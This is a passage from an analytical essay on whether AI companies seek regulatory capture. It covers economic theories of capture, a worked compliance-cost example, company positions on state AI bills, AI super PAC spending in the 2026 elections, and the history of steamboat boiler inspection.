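Here $M_p$ and $M_\pi$ are the effects on support of a slightly higher price and a slightly higher profit. The first is negative and the second positive, so $\pi'(p)$ is positive, and the industry would still earn more if the price rose. The regulator therefore gives the industry some of what it wants, but sets the price below the one the industry would choose. Exempting small companies from AI laws is consistent with this model, because it removes thousands of potential opponents and does little harm to anyone else.

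Olson's argument can also predict too little regulation. Protection from an AI catastrophe would benefit everyone slightly, while a few companies with good lobbyists would pay for it. Critics who cite Olson and Stigler against safety laws rarely mention this.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described a different kind of alliance in 1983. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers profited. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, applied the idea to AI in 2023, casting safety campaigners as Baptists and the heads of AI companies as possible bootleggers.

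Yandle's story explains how a law can pass, but not whether the law is a good one. Whether a Sunday ban reduces drunkenness doesn't depend on who makes money from it. Opponents of AI regulation have their own version of the alliance, in which sincere libertarians supply the principles and investors supply the campaign money.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost of serving each customer and $3 to its rivals' cost. If the market price then rises by $2, the large company earns $1 more from every customer it keeps. A rule increases the company's profit whenever it raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company alleged that large mine owners had agreed with a union to impose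 wages that small mines couldn't afford. The large mines used more machinery, so higher wages hurt them less.

The most extreme barrier is an agency that refuses to let anyone new in. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, offers the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). In 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, or major national airline. But the board was an economic regulator that set fares and routes, and a new airline had to persuade it that the public needed another one. Congress began ending those controls in 1978 but kept compulsory safety certification, and new airlines such as People Express soon entered the market. A certifier that judges only whether a product is safe is much less useful to incumbents than one that decides whether the market needs it.

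### A worked example

If audits and related work cost every covered developer a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $600 million would spend 3.3 percent.

Now suppose the burden weakens the smaller company enough that the larger one wins 10 percent of its sales. That is $60 million in extra revenue. At a profit margin of 40 percent, the larger company gains

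$$0.10 \times \$600\text{m} \times 0.40 = \$24\text{m}$$

After paying its own $20 million compliance bill, the larger company is $4 million better off, so it has a commercial reason to support the rule even if the audits make nobody safer. It gains from the rule as long as it wins more than 8.3 percent of its rival's sales. If the rule drove the rival out of business and the larger company won all the rival's customers, its net gain would be $220 million.

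The 10 percent figure is doubtful because a yearly audit fee is the same however many customers a developer serves, so it gives the smaller company no immediate reason to raise its prices. The company would lose sales only if it had to cut research, release models later or leave the market. Licensing would probably hurt newcomers more than an audit fee would, because a newcomer has nothing to sell while it waits for permission, whereas an established developer can keep selling its previous model.

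The larger company also has to win the sales itself. If five large developers shared the $60 million equally, each would gain $4.8 million and pay $20 million. They would come out ahead only if at least five smaller rivals were in the same position. With only about five frontier developers altogether, there may not be enough middle-sized rivals to make this worthwhile.

### What an exemption changes

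If the law exempts companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, the $600 million company pays nothing and keeps its customers. The larger company still pays $20 million but wins none of those customers, so its $4 million gain becomes a $20 million loss. It would then need some other reason to support the rule.

The actual threshold in California and Illinois, $500 million in revenue, would not help the $600 million company. It would help a $400 million company, which would otherwise spend 5 percent of its revenue on compliance. But a company that grows past $500 million takes on the full $20 million cost at once, and at a 40 percent margin it needs another $50 million in sales to cover that cost. Legislators could soften the jump by phasing in the duties or by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

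Anthropic's main defence is that it helped create the exemption. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei wrote that the company had proposed an early version of the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. He told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Kahn reports that in August 2026 Amodei said the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors.

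This is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would crush ordinary startups. Amodei also argues that Anthropic would be foolish to harm startups because tens of thousands of them are its customers. That argument is weaker, because those customers mostly build products on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could still gain from the difficulties of a company that trains a competing model.

Revenue is also a poor measure of such a competitor. A new laboratory may spend billions of dollars on training before it sells anything, and it would escape the heavier duties under the state laws. Anthropic's 2026 framework would cover it based on spending alone, and the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, which also includes a spending test, would cover it once it had modest sales. These spending tests make sense for safety, because a model can be dangerous whether or not it makes money, but they also cover the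 companies most likely to challenge the leaders. Still, $20 million is only 2 percent of a $1 billion budget, so it is unlikely to stop a company that can raise the rest.

Open-weight developers have a problem that a revenue exemption doesn't solve. They can't monitor users or withdraw a faulty model, as a law might require, once strangers have downloaded the weights. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* predicts that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would. Free models are also the closest substitute for paid ones, so Stigler's theory predicts that companies selling access to closed models will ask the government to restrict them. As an example, Dickinson cites OpenAI's March 2025 recommendation that the US government ban models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which OpenAI described as "state-controlled". The security concern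 may be genuine, but a ban would also remove a cheap competitor.

### Which companies supported which rules

Raising rivals' costs would benefit some companies and not others, so the theory predicts which companies should support which laws. Their actual positions have matched those predictions in some cases but not others.

| Proposal | What the theory predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of powerful models (2023) | The market leader supports it; newcomers and open-weight developers oppose it | OpenAI, then the leader, proposed it; LeCun attacked it |
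| California SB 1047 (2024): outside audits for models costing over $100 million to train | The richest developers support it | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic gave it hesitant support |
| California SB 53 (2025): disclosure, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers that already publish support it; exempt startups are indifferent | Anthropic supported it; a16z opposes such rules |
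| Illinois SB 315 (2026): yearly audits above $500 million in revenue | Developers that already pay for outside checks support it | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it; trade groups that include Google and Meta opposed its audits |

Altman's request for licensing in 2023 is the best evidence for the critics. OpenAI led the market, and a licence would have been hardest for newcomers to get. Three years later, when it faced stronger competitors, OpenAI argued in its blueprint against a single gatekeeper. Altman's more recent idea, according to Axios, is a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. A newcomer that failed to get a certificate could lose much of its market, so the details of certification would matter.

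SB 1047 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the fixed cost of regulation favours the largest companies. Google and Meta should have welcomed the bill on that theory, but they fought it. Anthropic, which was far smaller, told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic had first obtained amendments, one of which limited the state's power to sue developers before any harm occurred. A company trying to burden its rivals would have had little reason to seek that limit.

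The debate over SB 53 followed a similar pattern. The Decoder called Anthropic the only major AI company to back the bill openly. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Newsom not to drive startups out of California with new regulation, though he did not name SB 53. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage". OpenAI was citing startups' interests to argue against rules that would mainly bind large developers like itself.

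The extra cost of complying with a rule seems to predict a company's position on it better than the company's size does. Anthropic already did much of what it wanted the law to require, so a mandate would mainly burden its rivals. Dickinson warns that large technology firms often present their own internal practices as "best practices" that others then struggle to copy. But a company that sincerely believed in a safety measure would also adopt it early and then ask for it to become law, so its public position would be the same whichever motive it had.

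OpenAI's change of mind between 2025 and 2026 has a simpler explanation. States were passing laws anyway, and OpenAI wanted Congress to replace them with one standard. Once regulation looked unavoidable, supporting a fairly mild version was more useful than opposing all of it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats regulatory capture as a reason to avoid a central AI regulator, but notes that big technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new barriers.

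a16z has a financial reason to oppose the state laws, even though they exempt most startups from their heavier duties. Venture investors make most of their money from the few companies that grow very large, and those companies would cross the threshold. The firm has also backed xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which train their own models. Its claim to speak for "Little Tech" is therefore only partly accurate.

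### The opposite accusation

Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use safety technology to weaken regulation. They adapt an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how file-sharing programmers had designed their software to get around copyright law. A company can use technology to reduce its burden under an existing law by moving its conduct outside the law's scope. It can also use technology to influence future law by persuading officials that stricter rules are unnecessary.

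One of their examples of avoidance is a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard used encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Encryption kept each company from reading the other's customer records, a protection Google emphasised. Encryption also supported an argument that privacy laws did not apply, because the companies were no longer handling identifiable data. In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that privacy-protecting methods would make it hard to prove compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on training data. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for those methods.

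Yew and Judge's account of model testing is more directly relevant to audits. They say companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which makes voluntary safety frameworks look sufficient, but call the science of testing too young when a legislature proposes binding rules. Anthropic, for example, has called its evaluations "strong evidence" of what a model can do, but in 2024 its CEO, Dario Amodei, told California that the "nascency" of the same science was a reason not to "legislate too prescriptively, too early".

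A company could reasonably rely on its own tests to decide whether to release a model while opposing a law that requires them, since it can change its tests much faster than a legislature can change a law. But it is difficult to see why tests good enough for that decision are too unreliable for a regulator to examine. NetChoice's complaint that nobody has written auditing standards for frontier AI raises the same problem. Anthropic has stopped making the argument and now wants compulsory evaluation.

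Open-model companies have also sought favourable rules. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final text exempts it except for high-risk and certain other uses. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California to add open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Some open-model developers are therefore large companies with their own lobbyists, although Sacks treats open-model developers as likely victims of regulatory capture.

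Yew and Judge say the technologies may work as advertised. They study how a safety measure affects a company's legal position, whatever the company intended. This approach is also the main weakness of their argument, because almost any precaution a company takes before a law exists could make the law seem less urgent. The theory needs evidence that officials dropped or weakened a rule because of the precaution.

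There is some evidence that companies prefer voluntary arrangements to binding ones. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US government in August 2024 with the fierce opposition to SB 1047 from much of the industry. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, dismisses Anthropic's draft federal bill as "a bad joke" and quotes the narrow conditions under which the government could block a model. A bill that lets the government intervene so rarely would do little to keep out competitors. If the bill serves Anthropic's interests, it probably does so by displacing stricter state laws.

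Dickinson's main example of regulation that entrenched large companies is a privacy law that California legislators hurried through in 2018 to head off a tougher ballot initiative funded by a property developer. Industry lobbyists softened the wording, and small firms probably faced higher costs in proportion to their size. But the large companies also escaped the stronger rules that voters might have approved, so the case supports Yew and Judge's argument at least as well as Dickinson's.

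### Capture through information

Companies can also influence a regulator by overloading it with information. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, called this "information capture" in 2010. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they ignore an important comment. A rich industry can therefore submit so much technical material that agency staff spend their time answering it, while smaller groups can't keep up.

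Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of regulatory capture in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract each comment's citations and checked the method against human-labelled examples. At equal length, comments from universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

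Tran and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that companies bury officials in scientific papers, but it isn't a very direct test of Wagner's theory. Wagner was worried about volume, and a comparison at equal length removes differences in volume. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports attached to comments. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the detailed arguments to the groups that represent them.

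Companies may exert much of their influence before the public is asked to comment. In a 2011 study of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner and two colleagues found that industry supplied about four-fifths of the comments and also had far more private contact with officials while they were drafting the rules. AI companies have similar opportunities, since government scientists need access to the companies' models and staff to learn how frontier AI works.

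### What it would take to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss think people make the accusation far too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask anyone who alleges capture to establish three things:

1. what the public interest required, with a defence of that judgement;
2. that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about.

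A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, because the rule may also benefit the public. Air-traffic control, for example, benefits both airlines and passengers. Carpenter showed in an earlier model of drug approval that even an honest regulator can favour established companies, because it knows more about them and so has less reason for doubt. He also distinguishes capture that keeps out competitors from "corrosive" capture, in which companies make regulation weaker than the public interest requires. Sacks alleges the first kind, while Yew and Judge describe something closer to the second.

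SB 53 is a partial test. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. The analysis does not say which opponents obtained which concession. Whether this was corrosive capture depends on whether the audits would have been worth having. The higher threshold also freed companies earning between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties, whereas larger companies plotting to burden smaller rivals would have tried to keep them covered.

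The evidence that large developers want to keep competitors out is weaker. Proof might be a company asking for a lower threshold without a good safety reason, or for a test that only one company's systems could pass. Anthropic's 2026 framework comes closest to this, because it combines its spending test with the EU's low computing threshold. That would cover more potential rivals, but Anthropic can point out that newer models may become dangerous with less computation.

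## What lobbying and election money have obtained

AI companies and their investors fund lobbying and election campaigns on both sides of the argument over mandatory oversight. The sums are fairly well documented, although some donors stay hidden. The effect of the money is much harder to measure, because a bill that companies oppose can fail for other reasons, and a candidate they support might have won anyway.

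Lobbying grew first. The consumer group Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them (cited in Wei, Ezell and colleagues, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. *Paying for Power*, a newsletter article from The Reform Compass, counts 307 lobbyists working for a group of technology companies in the first quarter of 2026. Federal disclosures don't break spending down by subject, so nobody outside the companies knows how much of it went into fighting audits rather than, say, copyright claims or limits on data centres.

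### Who is spending on elections

American companies may not give money directly to candidates for Congress, but since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC* in 2010, they have been able to spend unlimited amounts on independent advertising. Most of this money goes through super PACs, which collect unlimited donations and buy advertisements for or against candidates. A super PAC must name its donors and may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Some non-profits also spend on elections without naming their donors, and critics call their funds "dark money".

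Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that donations from AI developers, executives and investors to both kinds of group totalled more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms. Most of the known donations went to three networks.

| Network | Main known donors | Money raised | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
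| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Over $140 million by April 2026, by its own count | Light regulation and one national rulebook |
| Meta's four committees | Meta | Over $65 million | State candidates friendly to the industry |
| Public First | Anthropic ($20 million in February 2026); Dario Amodei ($1 million) | At least $50 million for its non-profit arm by June 2026 | Stronger safeguards; no preemption without them |

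The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 with $100 million behind it (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives a figure of $140 million, which includes the network's affiliates. But Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports a tally of federal filings that showed only a little over $75 million raised by June. Pledges and money held by affiliates probably explain much of the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, says the network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

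Public First also has undisclosed donors. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker, lists $30 million from undisclosed sources alongside Anthropic's $20 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the non-profit could not spend Anthropic's money on elections. The grant can still increase election spending, because if it pays for research or issue advertising, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

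According to the same tracker, Meta's groups had spent only $1.9 million by June, through committees for state races in Texas and Illinois. Its two largest committees, with $65 million between them, were inactive.

The two main networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office points out that both support some guardrails, including protections for children online. They differ most over whether a federal standard should override state laws.

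### The primaries

Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

Most of the money was spent in support of Bores, so his defeat does not clearly show the industry punishing a regulator. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together these come to about $23 million, slightly more than Sledge's total, perhaps because the two counts cover different dates or groups. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores did not send an opponent of regulation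 to Congress. One critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. Bores thought the spending had made voters pay more attention to AI.

Elsewhere, voters often had no way to tell that an advertisement had anything to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called a Texas candidate, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found the network's Democratic arm praising a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA". These opposing messages make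 sense for a donor who wants friends in both parties. Gober won his primary, but his win is not evidence of what Texans think of AI rules.

Pressure on individual legislators did not always work either. The White House pushed Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate, and Axios reported in June that he had won.

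### The general election

Both networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated that, by late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for".

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which Stan cites. The figure may still change a little, because Stan published it two days after the vote, before the committees had filed their post-election reports. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of this on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

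Its largest spending on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said before the election that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republicans supported by either network lost, including Public First's own, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. A president's party usually loses seats in the midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives some of the credit to anger over data centres, but voters who dislike a nearby data centre may have no opinion about safety audits.

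### Why spending does not prove effect

Suppose a super PAC supports 20 candidates in safe seats, each of whom already has a 95 percent chance of winning. It can expect to announce 19 victories even if its advertisements change no votes. What matters is how much the money altered each candidate's chances:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{win with the money}) - P(\text{win without it})$$

Nobody can observe the same race both with and without a given amount of spending. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt partly got around this problem by studying House elections in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once, which held constant most of what made one candidate more appealing than the other. He found that an extra $100,000 of spending moved the result by only about a third of a percentage point.

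Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion in 2018 after combining the results of 49 field experiments. Advertising and canvassing in general elections had almost no effect, on average, on how people voted. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't simply choose their own party's candidate. If AI money changed any results in 2026, it was more likely to do so in the spring primaries than in November.

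Money can also buy influence without changing any votes. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that was requesting meetings with congressional offices. The group told some randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors. Those offices sent a member of Congress or a senior aide three to four times as often as the others did. Such a meeting gives a donor a chance to argue for removing a particular clause.

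The effect of threats is even harder to measure. Both AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent about $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. A state legislator might drop an audit bill for fear of the same treatment, and the spending records would not show it. Election results can overstate the money's influence if the winners would have won anyway, or understate it if the main effect was to keep bills from being written. Tracking particular bills gives better evidence of influence, although their outcomes usually have more than one explanation too.

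### California: the veto of SB 1047

Google, Meta, OpenAI and a16z all opposed California's SB 1047. The bill's opponents won some concessions in the legislature, which dropped a proposed new state agency from the bill. Both houses then passed it comfortably in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom said the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security. People outside the big companies also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would hurt academic research, though a16z had invested in her startup. Newsom vetoed roughly one in six bills that reached him that year, so a veto was not in itself unusual.

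Still, this is probably the best case for the view that lobbying worked. The bill needed only the governor's signature, so opponents had to persuade only one person. His state's budget depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry, which gave him a reason to listen to the industry's concerns even without lobbying. SB 53, which he signed a year later, did not require audits.

### New York: the amendments to the RAISE Act

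New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and industry groups spent the next six months asking Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments. The amendments removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

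The opponents failed to stop the law but got its strongest provision removed. Lobbying is an obvious explanation. Leading the Future had also named Bores as its first target a month before the signing, although this threatened him, not Hochul.

It is also plausible that Hochul would have asked for the same changes without any pressure, to avoid conflicting state rules. California had enacted SB 53 in September, and most of the amendments brought New York's law into line with it. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul acted, which made it safer to have a law that resembled another state's. New York's governors often sign bills on condition that the legislature amends them. And the final law still gives companies much less time than California's to report incidents, which is hard to explain if Hochul was simply giving them what they wanted.

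### Congress: the attempts to override state laws

Opponents of state regulation have wanted preemption more than anything else, and so far they have not got it.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate tried tying the ban to broadband funding instead, then removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In November, Republican leaders looked for another bill to attach the ban to, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered the annual defence bill, but Congress passed it without the ban.

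The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representative Trahan supported the draft, but other House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). None that overrode state laws had passed by early December.

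The industry had influence despite these defeats, since it persuaded the House once. But it ran into opponents whom money could not easily sway. Republican governors and attorneys general did not want to lose powers to Washington. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, was protecting a Tennessee law that stops people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices. Child-safety campaigners feared that a ban would override their laws too.

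The sponsors of preemption have also softened their terms. In 2025 they wanted ten years of preemption and proposed no federal safety rules in return. A year later they were asking for three years and offering twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. Democrats will probably ask for still more once they control Congress in January.

The industry has done better with the White House. Trump's December 2025 order created the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws. The Campaign Legal Center argues that technology companies' donations after the 2024 election, including large sums for Trump's inauguration, earned clear "returns" in policy. But the Republican platform had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI months before anyone donated to the inauguration, so the donors may have been rewarding a policy they already expected. Trump's order has also met opposition. Broadband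 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

### Illinois: the passage of SB 315

Illinois legislators refused NetChoice's requests to remove or delay the mandatory audit, and the bill became law in July 2026 even though Meta had a committee for Illinois elections.

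Democrats control both houses of the Illinois legislature by large margins, and most of the bill's text came from laws that California and New York had already passed. The industry was also split. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would both have to pay for a yearly audit, have endorsed the bill, so it is difficult to argue that the requirement would cripple AI companies. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, and if it had joined the trade groups again, the audit clause might not have survived.

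Companies won the amendments on proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns. So a company that supported the bill seems to have obtained more than the trade association that wanted to gut it. Legislators have much more reason to accommodate a supporter whose endorsement they want to keep than an opponent who will fight the bill however it is amended. If that explains the amendments, whether a company supports or opposes a law is a poor guide to its influence over the text.

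### Europe: outside evaluators and the high-risk delay

European lobbying mainly targeted the code of practice for general-purpose models and the start date of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. On the code, providers had called deep access for outside evaluators a "red line".

The providers won about half of the first argument. The final code, published in July 2025, still calls for outside evaluators to test the most capable models before release. But a provider can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could apply very widely if few evaluators exist. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) describes the code as growing weaker at every stage, until protections for human rights became optional.

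But the drafters also had a legal problem. The Act requires providers to evaluate their models, but its preamble allows "internal or independent external testing", so a code that made outside testing compulsory in every case would have required more than the law did.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the AI Act's high-risk duties. The EU eventually delayed those duties by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act and by 12 months for AI inside regulated products. The companies also wanted to delay the rules for general-purpose models, but those took effect on time.

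Birhane and colleagues cite the Commission's plan to "simplify" the Act as an example of officials adopting industry's demands uncritically. But the delay also had a practical cause. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following European technical standards, and the standards bodies had missed their deadline. Some governments had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. Even an official with no sympathy for the companies might have hesitated to enforce unfinished requirements. Missing standards justify a delay only until they are ready, however, and the new dates are fixed whether or not they are.

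### What research on influence has found

The pattern across these cases fits a 2009 study of American lobbying by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who followed 98 policy issues. They reported that the side with more money won only slightly more often than the other. The side defending existing policy had a much larger advantage, because most attempts to change a law fail. AI companies succeeded in California, where they needed a governor to block legislation, but failed in Congress, where they needed a majority to pass it. Illinois and the European delay fit the pattern less well, but in Illinois the companies disagreed with one another, and in Europe the missing standards helped their case.

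Research on AI companies has mostly examined how they seek influence, not how much they have. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts about the channels the industry used. None of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They brought up agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10.

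Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would keep out new competitors. Their view is closer to Yew and Judge's than to David Sacks's. But the 17 interviews show only what some well-informed people believed, and they took place before the fight over SB 1047 ended and before any of the AI super PACs existed.

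Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, then looked for them in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common argument in the articles for treating companies leniently was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers call the situation an emergency, but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count depends on what journalists choose to cover, and a public dispute over a bill is more likely to be covered than a quiet meeting about a definition, even if the meeting matters more.

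Tran and colleagues' study of public comments has better data but the same gap: it shows what companies told federal agencies, but it can't show whether the agencies listened, partly because many of the proposals never became rules. The study also found that 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis accounted for 55 percent of all the citations that organisations made to their own work. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, and thirteen were civil-society groups.

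Tran and colleagues also cite a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which suggests why a mention is weak evidence of influence. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-funded groups only to reject them, apparently to make the rule easier to defend in court.

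## How other industries came to accept outside inspection

Most industries now subject to outside inspection fought it at first, though a few asked for it, as some AI developers do today. Steamboats, electrical goods, aviation, medicines, nuclear power and chemicals are well-documented American cases. Companies in these industries rarely accepted inspection because they were persuaded it was a good idea. The resulting inspections ranged from very effective to nearly useless.

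### Steamboats

The steamboat industry was the first in America to face federal safety regulation. Boats on the Ohio and Mississippi used high-pressure boilers, and the pumps that fed them water ran off the paddle-wheel shaft. When a boat stopped for passengers, the pumps stopped too, but the crew usually kept the fire burning to save time. The water level fell, the exposed metal overheated, and the weakened boiler could burst. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 boats that blew up on western waters in the three decades after the first deadly explosion, in 1816.

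Steamboat owners thought boiler safety was nobody else's business. After a boiler explosion at Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury sent two investigators to question steamboat men, who refused to help. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. They recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties.

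Congress did nothing about steamboat explosions until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people, and then it ignored much of the advice it had received. Its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months but set no standard for passing. A judge appointed an inspector when an owner applied for one, and the owner paid the inspector $5. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that these fees were the inspectors' only income and that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

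By 1852, steamboat owners on the east coast tended to oppose a stronger law, while those in the west wanted a better inspection system. Western owners also wanted the government to license engineers, perhaps because owners who hired only trained engineers had higher costs than those who didn't. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, says that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the new law. That may be too high, since Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole year.

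The law the U.S. Congress passed that August fixed most of the first one's weaknesses. Inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Under the Act's text, owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspections, although Langlois and colleagues describe the government as paying. The money now went to the Treasury, which paid inspectors a fixed salary, and an inspector who accepted any other fee lost the job and could go to prison. If inspectors refused a certificate, no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had fixed the problem. This made it hard for owners to do what Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping".

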